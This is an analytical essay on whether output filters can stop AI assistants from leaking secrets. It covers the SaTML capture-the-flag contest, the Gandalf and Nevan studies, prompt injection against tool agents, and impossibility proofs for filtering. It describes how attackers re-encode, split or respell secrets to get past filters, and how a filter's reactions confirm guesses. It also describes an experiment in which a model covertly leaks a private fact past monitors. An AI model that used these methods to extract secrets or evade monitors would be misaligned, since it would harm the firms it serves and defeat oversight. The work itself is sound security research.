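The summary gives the target, the price and the date, but the longest phrase it shares with the memo is "on 14 March". A filter that blocks shared runs of five words, as strict as the one Zhang and colleagues tested, would let it through. The keyword list would catch it because the summary contains all three listed items. The reply to the sales manager, which got past that list, shares only the words "the", "March", "for", "and" and "will" with the memo.

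Rearranging the sentences defeats the fingerprint filter, and describing the listed items instead of naming them defeats the keyword filter. An assistant may do both when it writes a short, discreet answer for a colleague.

### What a looser match costs

A looser filter that blocked any three-word run from the memo would stop the summary. It would also stop a message saying that the office will close on Friday, because the memo contains "will close on". It would still miss the reply to the sales manager, which doesn't share even two consecutive words with the memo.

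Ippolito and colleagues chose runs of ten tokens as a compromise, because shorter runs are often common phrases and longer ones let more copied text through. Even at ten, the filter would have interfered with a lot of legitimate writing. In a standard collection of summaries of US congressional bills, 88.6% of the reference summaries contained at least one forbidden sequence. Some of these sequences were names of laws, which can't be paraphrased. Others were the Bloom filter's false matches. At a false-match rate of 1% per lookup, a text with 100 sequences has a 63% chance of at least one. MemFree only replaces a token when it finds a match, but a DLP filter that blocked the whole message would do much more damage at the same error rate.

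A semantic filter avoids counting words, but someone still has to decide how much of a secret a text may suggest before the filter blocks it. Researchers who measure leaks have the same difficulty. El Yagoubi and colleagues combined a detector for planted markers, another for structured fields such as identity numbers, and a language model as judge. *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of agents that pass work to one another, used both exact matching and a language model that sorted outputs into exact leaks, paraphrases, hints at the category of the secret, and no leak. Its researchers treated neither method as the truth. They also had two outsiders score 130 outputs separately and counted only the leaks that both flagged. That gives a study a cautious minimum, but a firm that blocked only the clearest cases would let the doubtful ones out.

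### Filters that learn a model's usual mistakes

Pattern-based filters can do better with summaries than the Norvale example suggests. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) reports that a given model tends to repeat the same few mistakes. Its method, PALLA, collects a model's bad outputs, sorts them by type of error, and has a larger language model write short pattern rules that recognise each type. It discards any rule that would reject more than about 1% of good outputs. The remaining rules check the text as the model writes it, and when one matches, the software abandons that attempt and the model tries again.

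One of their tests used dialogues between employees and a personnel department. Five models had to summarise each dialogue without giving the employee's name, phone number, identity number, email address or other contact details. The researchers learned rules from 100 dialogues and tested them on 50 others, which each model summarised ten times. For four of the models, the rules detected between 83% and 95% of the leaking summaries. The fifth, Gemma 3 12B, leaked in only nine of its 500 summaries, and the rules detected five of those.

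The summaries also stayed useful, with about as many of the permitted facts as before, such as requests for time off or training. Generating them took 26.5% more tokens on average. A firm whose assistant summarises personnel files would have good reason to want such a filter.

The rules mostly caught names. In four of the five models, fewer than a quarter of the leaking summaries contained any other protected detail. Names are easier to catch because models introduce them in predictable ways. One rule matches "named", "called" or a similar phrase followed by a capitalised word. It needs no list of employees, so it also works on people the filter's developers have never heard of. On average, rules learned from one model recognised 68% of the leaks from the others.

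Nobody in the experiment was trying to get a name past the rules. A user who wanted one could ask for it in a form the rules don't cover, but the researchers did not test this.

Kim and colleagues also counted a summary as leaking only if it contained the exact protected value from the dataset. When the rules stop a model from writing a name, it may instead write "the employee", which is what the firm wants, or a job title that only one person holds, which identifies that person. The test would have counted both summaries as safe. Similarly, GPT-Neo produced near-copies when MemFree blocked exact copies, and Ippolito and colleagues noticed only because they also measured similarity. Kim and colleagues did not measure paraphrased leaks, so the true reduction could be smaller than they reported.

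The method also needs many past leaks to learn from, as the poor result for Gemma shows. A personnel department produces dialogues containing names every day, but the firm is buying Norvale only once and has no earlier leaks about the deal from which to learn a rule.

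## A public contest to guard a short secret

A public contest in early 2024 tested filters against people who were trying hard to get past them, which Kim and colleagues' experiment did not. The organisers of SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, invited teams to protect a short secret and then to steal one another's. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results.

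### The rules

The secret was a random string of six letters and digits, which the organisers placed in the model's standing instructions. Capital and small letters counted as different, so each character had 62 possible values. That made about 57 billion possible strings, or 36 bits, too many for anyone to guess the secret without getting some information out of the model.

A defence could have three parts. Instructions told the model how to treat the secret. A Python filter received the conversation, the model's reply and the secret, and could change or delete the reply before the user saw it. A language-model filter sent the reply to a language model with instructions to edit it. Each part was limited to 512 characters, too few for a long list of rules. Teams could enter one defence for each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 70B.

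A model that never answers leaks nothing, so every defence also had to pass a usefulness test. The organisers tested the defended models with questions from two standard benchmarks and with trial conversations. They disqualified defences that made a model much less useful, for example by cutting it off after a fixed number of questions. The secret also had to stay in the model's context, although the obvious precaution for a real firm would be to remove it. Teams submitted 72 defences, and 44 passed.

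The attackers could first practise against every defence as much as they wanted. In the scored round, they lost points for each chat and had ten guesses at each secret.

### What the winning filters looked for

All three winning teams put decoy secrets in the instructions for the model to give away instead of the real one. Their filters had less in common.

The Python filter of the winning team, Hestia, searched each reply for anything close to the secret or a decoy, ignoring capitalisation and special characters and allowing for one missing character. If it found a match, the user received an empty reply. Otherwise, the filter put the text into capitals, and a language model then restored normal capitalisation. A model can do this for ordinary prose but not for a random string, because nothing in the text shows which of the string's letters were capitals. A secret with five letters and one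 digit has 2⁵ = 32 possible capitalisations, so an attacker who knew every character but not the capitalisation would find the right version within ten guesses less than a third of the time.

RSLLM, which came second, also scrambled capitals, and it removed the secret if the model spelled it out letter by letter. Its language-model filter blocked replies that seemed to reveal the secret in some other format, but the team didn't rely on this filter because attackers could adapt to it. Hestia used a language-model filter only for capitalisation, because the filter made unwanted edits when given more complicated tasks.

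WreckTheLine, which placed third, used a program instead of a language-model filter. The program searched for the secret as written and in Base64, Base32 and hexadecimal.

These precautions helped. According to the organisers' results notice, *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, 2024), attackers broke Hestia's two defences only three times in total. Five teams broke RSLLM's best defence and six broke WreckTheLine's, while most of the other defences were each broken by many teams.

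### How the attackers got through

The attackers had the model respell the secret, split it into pieces, re-encode it, or mention it while answering an indirect request. When a filter removed the capitalization, they had the model say separately which letters were capitals.

Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. WreckTheLine and Hestia each broke all 42 that were not their own. WreckTheLine did so in a week and broke more than 30 on the first day.

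Of the 163 registered teams, 65 attacked and 35 extracted at least one secret. The attacking teams held 137,063 chats, of which 5,461, or 4%, succeeded. There were 1,186 pairings of a team with a defence, and the team got a secret in 610 of them, or 51%. The 51% rate is more relevant to a firm worried about a persistent employee, because a team could try the same defence hundreds of times.

Attacks also succeeded more often in longer conversations. About 3% of chats with a single message from the attacker revealed the secret, compared with about 11% of those with four to seven. Part of the difference may be that attackers kept going when a chat looked promising. Still, a filter that examines each reply separately can miss a secret that the model reveals over several replies.

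Hestia noticed that six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, even though GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better. Attackers had more trouble getting GPT-3.5 to comply, but when it did, it could follow complicated instructions for disguising the secret. Llama 2 complied more readily but usually changed the secret only slightly, so filters could catch it. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern when they tested a five-word overlap filter on models of different sizes.

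The contest doesn't prove that a better filter would also have failed, since the teams had little space and could not anticipate everything. There is a separate, formal argument that no filter can recognise every encoding.

### When a filter confirms a guess

A filter can also reveal the secret. Some attackers had a string that might have been the secret or a decoy. Instead of using one of their ten guesses, they got the model to write the string and checked whether the filter changed the reply. Some filters changed a reply only when it contained the real secret, so a change confirmed that the string was the secret.

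Other filters replaced individual characters of the secret wherever they occurred, which damaged ordinary answers in a way that showed which characters the secret contained. An attacker with no other clue may have to test 57 billion strings against a filter that reacts only to the whole secret. If the filter reacts to each character separately, 62 tests identify all the characters, and if the six are different, only 720 possible orders remain.

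The organisers were not surprised, because some of them had studied the problem before. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) examined filters that stop a model from repeating its training text. An attacker can guess part of that text and ask for something the filter would have to block if the guess were right. If the model produces the output anyway, the guess was wrong. The researchers used this method to extract private keys, a kind of credential, from the training text of a public model. It works even for keys the model never memorised, because the filter compares outputs with the training text itself.

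The Norvale keyword list has the same flaw. Suppose the sales manager has heard that the firm is taking over one of ten competitors. The manager asks the assistant what each one sells, which is public information. Nine answers arrive normally, and the filter blocks the one about Norvale. The manager now knows the target, a gain of log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. This works even if the assistant has never read the memo, because the filter's keyword list contains the target's name.

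This violates noninterference because what the manager sees depends on which company the firm is buying. The firm can remove this dependence by putting all ten names on the list, since a block would then no longer reveal the target. But the sales staff could no longer use the assistant to discuss competitors. Hestia and WreckTheLine did something similar on a small scale by making their filters react to decoys as well as to the real secret, but their decoys never changed, so attackers learned to recognise them.

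Because of this weakness, I doubt that blocking is always the safe choice when a filter is uncertain. Masking is often worse, because the marker shows exactly where the sensitive text was.

### Old models, keen attackers and an artificial secret

In some ways the contest was harder for defenders than protecting a secret in an ordinary office would be. It used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are very old models. Attackers had prizes to win and unlimited practice, while defenders could not update their filters once the attacks began. The usefulness rules also effectively prevented defenders from locking out a user who kept triggering the filter, as a real firm could.

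In other ways the defenders' task was easier, because their filters knew the exact secret and it had only one correct form. The organisers point out that filtering should be harder for ideas, or for large amounts of information such as other customers' data. However, six characters fit into almost any reply, and an attacker would need far longer to disguise a whole customer database and get it past a filter.

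A later online game, Gandalf, better shows how much combined safeguards can do. Players try to get a password out of a language model. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) analysed 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Separate levels used a filter that looked for certain strings, a language model that judged whether the user was acting suspiciously, and detailed instructions to the model guarding the password. The hardest level combined all three.

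Players reached that level only after beating each safeguard separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the model's assigned task. One reason is that the safeguards caught different attacks. When the researchers sent the final prompts from earlier sessions to all three safeguards, only 14.5% triggered every one. This supports AWS's case for defence in depth.

But the firm needs every employee to fail to get the secret. If each of 100 curious employees had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Once one person has the secret, the others can ask that person for it.

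Locking users out after repeated blocks helps with this. Pfister and colleagues simulated ending a session after three blocked messages and found that this would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the safeguards. The rule stops attackers who fail a few times before they succeed. It also limits how many guesses a user can check against the filter, but it wouldn't protect Norvale, because a single block is enough to confirm the name. Some honest users also lose their sessions.

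For accidental disclosure, the copying and summarising experiments are better evidence than either game.

### Newer models under attack

Models have become better at keeping secrets since 2024, but unevenly. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested 363 models through OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies. Their November 2026 study, called Nevan, gave each model a 16-character secret and told it never to reveal the secret in any form. The attacker was an AI agent steered by a human researcher.

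The agent got the exact secret at least once from 296 of 346 models, or 86%. The researchers discarded another 17 models, mostly because they could not test them with ordinary text.

Many of the 50 models that kept their secrets were among the newest from the leading companies, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Slightly older models from the same companies, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, revealed theirs. When only the most resistant models remained, the researcher and the agent held about 2,700 more conversations and obtained one more secret. This is good evidence that the best current models resist this kind of request far better than GPT-3.5 did. It doesn't show that they are safe, since the campaign used only one attacking agent and most attempts were a single message.

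Nevan did not test any output filters. It also counted a leak only if the secret appeared exactly, so a filter that searched for the secret could have blocked every leak in the study. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recommend checking outputs outside the model and keeping secrets out of its instructions. But their attacker had no filter to get past, and so had no reason to disguise the secret as the attackers at SaTML did.

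The study also found that a model's refusals can confirm a guess even when there is no filter. The researchers asked three models to repeat harmless text, which in some runs included a three-character fragment of the secret. Without the fragment, no model refused in 20 attempts. With it, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused 8 times out of 20 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 10 times. Some of MiMo's replies said that part of the text overlapped with something confidential. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated the text every time, so its replies did not confirm the guess in this test. The instruction not to reveal the secret may have caused the leak in the other two models, because they applied it to text the user had supplied.

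### Agents with tools

In the contest and in Nevan, the attacker talked directly to a model that had no tools. In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) tested prompt injection against agents that could use email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. They planted instructions in one tool's data to make the agent reveal a secret, often one stored in another tool.

They built ten agents from open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and tried 14 attack strategies in 20 combinations of tools. Every agent leaked the secret to at least one attack. Five defences, which either marked off untrusted text or screened incoming text for attacks, reduced the success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, depending on the model. With these defences, attacks on the worst agent, which used Llama 3.1 70B, still succeeded 24% of the time.

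The models revealed the secret more often when it was in a tool they could use. Llama 3.1 70B revealed it in 63% of attacks, compared with 22% when the secret was in its instructions and it had no tools. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 15% to 20%. In the version without tools, neither model revealed the secret in reply to harmless questions, so the attacks caused the leaks.

*Whispers in the Machine* tested models that were already well behind the leading ones when a security conference published it in July 2026, so its exact rates probably don't apply to newer agents. The effect of tools is more likely to last, because tools give an outsider a way to reach the agent and a way to get the secret out. None of the five defences checked what the agent sent out, so the results don't show how much an output filter would have helped.

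## Why no filter can recognise every re-encoded secret

The best filters in the contest searched for the secret in several encodings, and attackers found others. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that any filter has this weakness. They prove that if a model can encode its output in whatever way a reader asks, a filter that examines only the output must either block everything or risk missing forbidden text. They were concerned with harmful content such as malware, but the proof applies to any forbidden text, including a confidential memo.

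### Filters and reversible rewritings

In their definition, a filter starts from a set P of permitted texts. It leaves permitted texts alone and replaces all others:

f(x) = x if x is in P; otherwise f(x) = x′, where x′ is some text in P

The replacement is typically a refusal such as "I am unable to answer". The definition allows the filter to use any method to decide whether a text is in P, including a keyword list, a language model or human reviewers.

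A reversible rewriting g never turns two different texts into the same encoded text, so anyone who knows g can recover the original. Glukhov and colleagues require that if a text x is forbidden, its encoded form g(x) is also forbidden whenever the reader knows how to undo g. They call this invariance. It is a natural requirement for confidentiality, because a sales manager who can decode a message about Norvale learns as much as one who reads it in plain English.

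They also assume that if a user describes g, the model can work out its answer x and write g(x) instead.

### The proof with four messages

Suppose the office assistant can send only four messages:

- A: The canteen is closed today.
- B: The printer is working again.
- C: The lift is out of order.
- D: We are buying Norvale.

The firm forbids D and permits the others. There are 24 reversible rewritings of four messages, but the proof needs only three, each of which swaps D with a permitted message:

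| Assistant's real answer | Rewriting 1 | Rewriting 2 | Rewriting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | A | A |
| B | B | D | B |
| C | C | C | D |
| D | A | B | C |

1. The sales manager tells the assistant to use rewriting 1 and asks about takeovers. The real answer is D, so the assistant writes "The canteen is closed today."
2. The manager undoes the rewriting and learns about Norvale. By the invariance requirement, A is therefore forbidden for this manager.
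3. The filter sees only A and cannot tell whether the manager knows rewriting 1. To be certain of stopping the leak, it has to block A.
4. Rewriting 2 leads to the same conclusion about B, and rewriting 3 about C. The filter now blocks all four messages.

The only other consistent choice is to permit D as well, because then there is no forbidden message to disguise. A consistent filter therefore permits either every message or none. Glukhov and colleagues prove this for all texts up to any fixed length by pairing forbidden texts with an equal number of permitted ones and swapping them.

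The problem is even worse if the manager picks one of the 24 rewritings at random. Each of the four answers becomes A in six of them, so the assistant writes A with probability 1/4 whatever its real answer is. Seeing A therefore gives the filter no information about the real answer. The manager gains 2 bits from the same message if the four answers were equally likely beforehand. A one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message, has the same effect on long texts.

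### What the proof takes for granted

Step 3 is the easiest to dispute. The filter has to block A because A might be a disguised secret, although it nearly always means that the canteen is closed. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a secret rewriting, a filter that lets A through will be right in the other 99,999. The theorem rules out a filter that never misses a leak and still permits some output, but many firms would settle for one that rarely misses. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the paper, acknowledges that it studies worst cases and that demanding a guarantee may be too conservative.

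The reader also has to know how the secret was rewritten. In an accidental disclosure, nobody has agreed on a rewriting, so the theorem is irrelevant to whether a filter will catch the assistant's mistake. But a curious user can propose a rewriting in the chat, and an outsider can include one in a prompt injection.

The assumption about the model's abilities was doubtful in 2023, when models often made arithmetic mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that a model with a code-execution tool could satisfy it, and agents now routinely have one. The SaTML contest also suggests that the assumption becomes more realistic as models improve.

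A filter that reads the user's request as well as the output may notice the user proposing a way to re-encode the secret. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their theorem does not strictly apply to such filters. Even a filter that reads every message cannot always decode the output, because standard cryptographic methods let two parties agree on a key that an observer of the whole conversation cannot work out. The filter could still notice the key exchange and end the conversation.

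A firm could also block any output that doesn't look like ordinary prose. This would stop standard encryption, which produces random-looking text, but not a rewriting like the one above, in which every re-encoded secret is an ordinary sentence about the office.

### Semantic filters have the same limit

The theorem also covers semantic filters, which were its main target. Only someone who knows the rewriting can tell that "The canteen is closed today" means the firm is buying Norvale. A more intelligent filter could not detect the takeover from that sentence alone, because it would also need the rewriting that the manager and the assistant had agreed on.

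A keyword filter has an easier task because it only checks wording. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, note that software can enforce a list of banned phrases perfectly by reading each text once. Such a filter can block every text that contains the word "Norvale", but a text can still reveal the deal without using that word.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to filters that see both the request and the answer. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. Under this assumption, for any language model there is another, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard, and no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the original model's, even one that runs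 for longer than the model.

The result is limited because both the second model and the standard of harm are mathematical constructions, and nobody has shown that an ordinary office assistant behaves like that model. Ball and colleagues admit that some of their constructed models are contrived, but say that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency.

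### Programs and Rice's theorem

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument concerns programs. An agent can write a script that leaks a secret only when somebody runs it. Suppose the script does a long calculation and then, if the calculation ever finishes, emails the Norvale memo to a competitor. A filter can't determine whether the script leaks the memo without determining whether the calculation finishes.

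Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can correctly predict what every program will do. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as "gives the right answer for every input". No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The original theorem is about the results that programs return, so Amer and colleagues proved a version for actions, such as sending an email. Like the script above, their proof puts a calculation of unknown length before the forbidden action.

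Amer and colleagues also show that if a model can produce every possible text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. They add that a filter that is itself a language model faces the same limit.

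This argument applies only loosely to real agents, because their outputs have a maximum length. There are finitely many texts of up to 100 tokens, so a filter could in principle look up the correct verdict for each one in a table. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers for this reason. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries, which is far too many to build. Amer and colleagues show that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce a correct table for every length.

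A firm can often avoid the problem by restricting what programs may do. It can run a script in isolation for one minute, watch for forbidden actions, and then refuse to let it run for longer. It can also reject every script it cannot check, though this will exclude some harmless ones.

The argument from rewriting doesn't have this weakness, since it holds for texts of any fixed length. Amer and colleagues explain why the two results are compatible. A table can list a fixed set of forbidden texts, but in the rewriting argument, whether a text is forbidden also depends on what its recipient can decode, which no table of texts contains.

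### Worst cases and averages

None of these theorems gives an error rate. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set of forbidden texts and any pattern of everyday use, some filter never passes a forbidden text and wrongly blocks fewer than, say, one output in 1,000. This is possible because some finite collection of texts makes up more than 99.9% of what the agent writes. The filter passes the permitted texts in that collection and blocks everything else. It may be that nobody knows how to build this filter, but its existence shows that undecidability does not rule out very good average performance.

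An average over everyday use is less reassuring when someone is attacking, because attackers look for the rare outputs that the filter gets wrong. Amer and colleagues put a lower limit on the expected loss:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of requests that come from an attacker, σ is the attacker's success rate and λ is the minimum cost to the firm of a successful attack. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs at least $1 million, the firm loses at least $50 per request on average. The filter's accuracy on everyone else's messages does not change this figure.

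The firm can't derive σ from the theorems, so it has to measure it. The contest gives a rough idea of σ for very determined attackers and old models. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing a rule such as "the system must never reveal X" with a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and attacker.

### One sentence, two rules

A filter that examines single outputs has a further difficulty, which would remain even if nobody had agreed on a code and the filter understood every sentence perfectly. Suppose the assistant ends an email to the sales manager with "Have a good weekend." It might have chosen this over "Enjoy the weekend" in one of two ways:

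- It picks one of the two phrases at random, with equal probability.
- It writes "Have a good weekend" if the firm is buying Norvale and "Enjoy the weekend" if not.

If the manager initially thinks that a deal is as likely as not, and knows which rule the assistant follows, the leakage is as follows:

| Rule | Chance of "Have a good weekend" if there is a deal | Chance if there is no deal | Bits leaked |
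|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Choice depends on the memo | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The email is identical in both cases. The cases differ in what the assistant would have written without the deal, and the email does not contain that information.

Noninterference has involved this kind of comparison from the start. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define it by taking the full history of commands that people have given a computer, deleting those of one group, and replaying the rest. The first group does not interfere with a second group if the second group sees the same thing both times, for every possible history. (Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave out what a reader can infer by combining permitted answers, which is a separate problem.)

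Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies a limit on what filters can enforce. Schneider studied security mechanisms, such as firewalls, that watch a program one step at a time and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a mechanism can enforce a rule only if each run of the program can be judged without reference to other runs. "Do not send anything after reading this file" meets this condition, but "Do not let information flow from this file to the reader" does not, because whether information flows in one run depends partly on what would have happened in the others.

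Clarkson and Schneider (2009) later called requirements on whole sets of runs "hyperproperties", in *Hyperproperties*. One of their examples is a system that prints 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second system always prints the secret bit, which breaks the rule, even though the first system could have printed the same output. A filter that approved every output of the first system would therefore approve every output of the second.

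The probabilistic definition of noninterference is stricter. If the first system chooses among its three options with equal probability, it prints 1 two-thirds of the time when the secret is 1 and one-third of the time when the secret is 0. It therefore leaks about 0.08 bits per output, and a filter could not detect this leak from a single output either.

### Watching many messages

Watching for longer may not help the filter. If the assistant always writes "Have a good weekend", it may be following the second rule or it may just have a habit. The filter cannot tell which, because it sees only messages from the world in which the deal exists. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) points out that, for some requirements on sets of runs, no monitor can reach a verdict in any finite amount of time.

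Even exact statistics on an agent's messages may not be enough to detect a leak. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that reads an incident report and tells a second agent which of 16 routes to send it along. The report also contains a private yes-or-no fact that the second agent does not need. The researchers constructed two senders that route every incident correctly and produce the same messages with the same frequencies. One sender's messages reveal nothing about the private fact, while the other's reveal it every time. A monitor with the exact frequencies, but without the private fact behind each message, cannot tell the two senders apart.

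They also tested a small language model in the leaking role. A decoder recovered the private fact in all 8,192 test rounds, and the model chose the right route 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender. General-purpose monitors did no better than guessing. A monitor given the exact method could usually detect it from 16 messages, but not when the sender used a second method that preserved the message frequencies. The decoder for that second method still recovered the fact in 97.7% of rounds.

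This experiment shows that messages with normal wording and normal frequencies can still leak a private fact. It doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant leaks by accident, because the leak was deliberate and the private fact changed from round to round.

A firm can still enforce noninterference, but it has to control how the assistant runs instead of inspecting the output. Schneider notes that step-by-step mechanisms can enforce a stricter rule that implies confidentiality. One such rule is that once the assistant has read the memo, it may write only to the board and the lawyers. Software can check this in a single run, but the rule also blocks all harmless messages to other people.

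*Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes another technique, secure multi-execution, which runs a program several times at different security levels. The firm could run the assistant once with the memo, for the board, and once without it, for the sales manager. The reply to the manager then can't depend on the memo, but it may be bad advice, since an assistant that has never seen the memo would probably approve a team trip in the middle of March.

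### A menu of approved messages

Glukhov and colleagues identify one way for an output filter to give a guarantee. The firm writes a fixed set of messages and checks each one in advance, and the language model can only choose from that set. Their examples for an email assistant include templates for requesting a meeting, reporting project progress and reminding someone to pay an invoice.

A menu limits how much each answer can leak. With k messages to choose from, the uncertainty about which one will arrive is at most log₂ k bits, and it reaches this maximum when all k are equally likely. An answer can't reveal more about the secret than it contains in total, so

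I(S;O) ≤ H(O) ≤ log₂ k

The limit over n answers is n log₂ k bits. A refusal counts as one of the k messages, and so does silence if the reader can notice it. The last column of the table applies the limit to the six-character secret from the SaTML contest, which had about 36 bits.

| Messages on the menu | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers that could reveal the contest secret |
|---|---|---|
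| 1 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 1 | 36 |
| 16 | 4 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Any text of 100 tokens | About 1,560 | 1 |

A menu of approved messages is guaranteed to leak nothing only if it contains a single message. Glukhov and colleagues point out that with two, a user can agree with the model which message means 0 and which means 1, then extract a secret one bit at a time. They also argue that disguised text is very unlikely to match an approved message by chance. This is true of standard encryption, but a user who knows the menu can design a code that uses its messages. To prevent this, the firm would also have to restrict what users can ask, for instance by giving them a menu of requests.

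An assistant that can answer only "yes" or "no" reveals at most one bit per answer, so copying out a customer database would take millions of questions. But one honest answer about the team trip can reveal that there is a deal.

The true leak can be far below the limit of log₂ k if the task determines the right answer. Pandey and colleagues reduced each message in their experiment to one of the 16 routes, which could carry up to 4 bits. But the correct route did not depend on the private fact, so a sender could reveal that fact only by choosing wrong routes. They proved that the leak could be no more than twice the error rate, a limit of 0.028 bits in their test. The second agent made exactly the same decisions as before, so the menu did not make the system less useful for a narrow job such as routing. The menu would not have helped with the sales manager's question, where the correct answer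 depends on the secret.

An office assistant that had to choose its outputs from a fixed menu would be much less useful. It could confirm a meeting or forward an invoice, but it could not summarise a contract, explain a spreadsheet or write a reply that nobody had anticipated. Glukhov and colleagues note that if the requests also come from a menu and each has a fixed answer, a lookup table can replace the language model.

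Templates with blanks are more useful, but each blank increases the number of possible messages. A meeting request that names one of 100 colleagues, one of 250 working days and one of 16 starting times has 400,000 versions, so it can carry up to 18.6 bits. Identifying Norvale from a list of ten competitors and giving its closing date takes only about 12 bits. If the template also lets the assistant write any text as the topic, it no longer usefully limits how much information the message can carry. Some agent designs therefore restrict each blank to a short list of values.

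## Piecing a secret together from harmless answers

A user can learn a secret without getting the agent to encode it, if the agent truthfully answers enough ordinary questions. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 10,000). Someone who halves the remaining values with each question, starting with whether the PIN is above 4999, needs at most 14 answers to find it. Every answer is "yes" or "no", so a filter that searches outputs for the PIN has nothing to match. At a cash machine that allows three attempts, 12 answers are enough, because they leave at most three values to try.

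A filter that also read the questions would probably notice this user. But an assistant might volunteer a warning that the PIN is easy to guess because it is also a date. Only 366 of the 10,000 possible PINs are dates (written as day and month), so that remark gives away about 4.8 bits, more than revealing one of the digits would.

The impossibility theorem concerned outputs that disguise a secret. When someone pieces a secret together from harmless answers, each answer means what it appears to mean, so even a semantic filter that understood each one perfectly might approve them all.

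### Two averages and one salary

People who run statistical databases have had this problem for decades. Suppose a personnel assistant may give average salaries for groups of at least five people, but never one person's salary. An employee asks for the average salary in the ten-person legal team and gets $83,000. The employee then asks for the average among the nine who joined before this year and gets $80,000.

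10 × $83,000 − 9 × $80,000 = $830,000 − $720,000 = $110,000

Only one lawyer joined this year, so that figure is her salary. A larger minimum group size would not help, because the same subtraction works with groups of 500 and 499. Rounding both averages to the nearest $1,000 helps a little, because the employee then learns only that the lawyer earns between $100,500 and $119,500.

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that inaccurate answers can fail to protect secrets when someone can ask many questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result. Each of n people has a yes-or-no secret, such as whether they received a bonus. The attacker knows other facts that tell the people apart, and asks how many people in various groups received a bonus. If the attacker asks about every possible group, and every answer is off by at most 5%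 of n, the attacker can work out at least 80% of the secrets.

To prove this, suppose there are 100 employees and each answer is off by at most 5. The attacker searches for any list of 100 yeses and noes that is consistent with all the answers. At least one exists, because the true list is consistent with them.

1. Suppose the attacker's list is wrong about 21 people. It must then be wrong in the same direction about at least 11 of them. Say it has "no" for 11 people who did receive a bonus.
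2. The attacker asked about every group, including exactly these 11 people. The true count was 11, so the answer was at least 6.
3. By the attacker's list the count is 0, so the answer could have been at most 5.
4. Both cannot be true, so a consistent list is wrong about 20 people at most.

Asking about every possible group that can be formed from 100 people would take 2¹⁰⁰ questions, which is impossible in practice. Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that uses randomly chosen groups and needs only a number of questions proportional to the number of people, n. This attack requires the errors in the answers to be well below √n. With 10,000 employees, that means well below 100, or 1% of the employees. The attack can still work if a quarter of the answers are much less accurate.

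Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook on privacy: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." Some of them had exploited this weakness to attack Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent such attacks. The US Census Bureau demonstrated the problem on a much larger scale in 2018, and changed how it protected the 2020 census as a result.

### Splitting a forbidden question

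Glukhov and colleagues, whose paper contains the impossibility theorem, call the language-model version of this attack mosaic prompting. A user asks for harmless parts of a forbidden text in separate conversations and then assembles them. Their example is a malicious program whose separate functions all have ordinary uses. Filters on users' requests don't help much, because requests for harmless parts usually look harmless too.

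The user still has to know what to ask for and how the parts fit together. A model that writes out the alphabet has supplied every part of any secret made of letters, but only someone who already knew the secret could put them in order.

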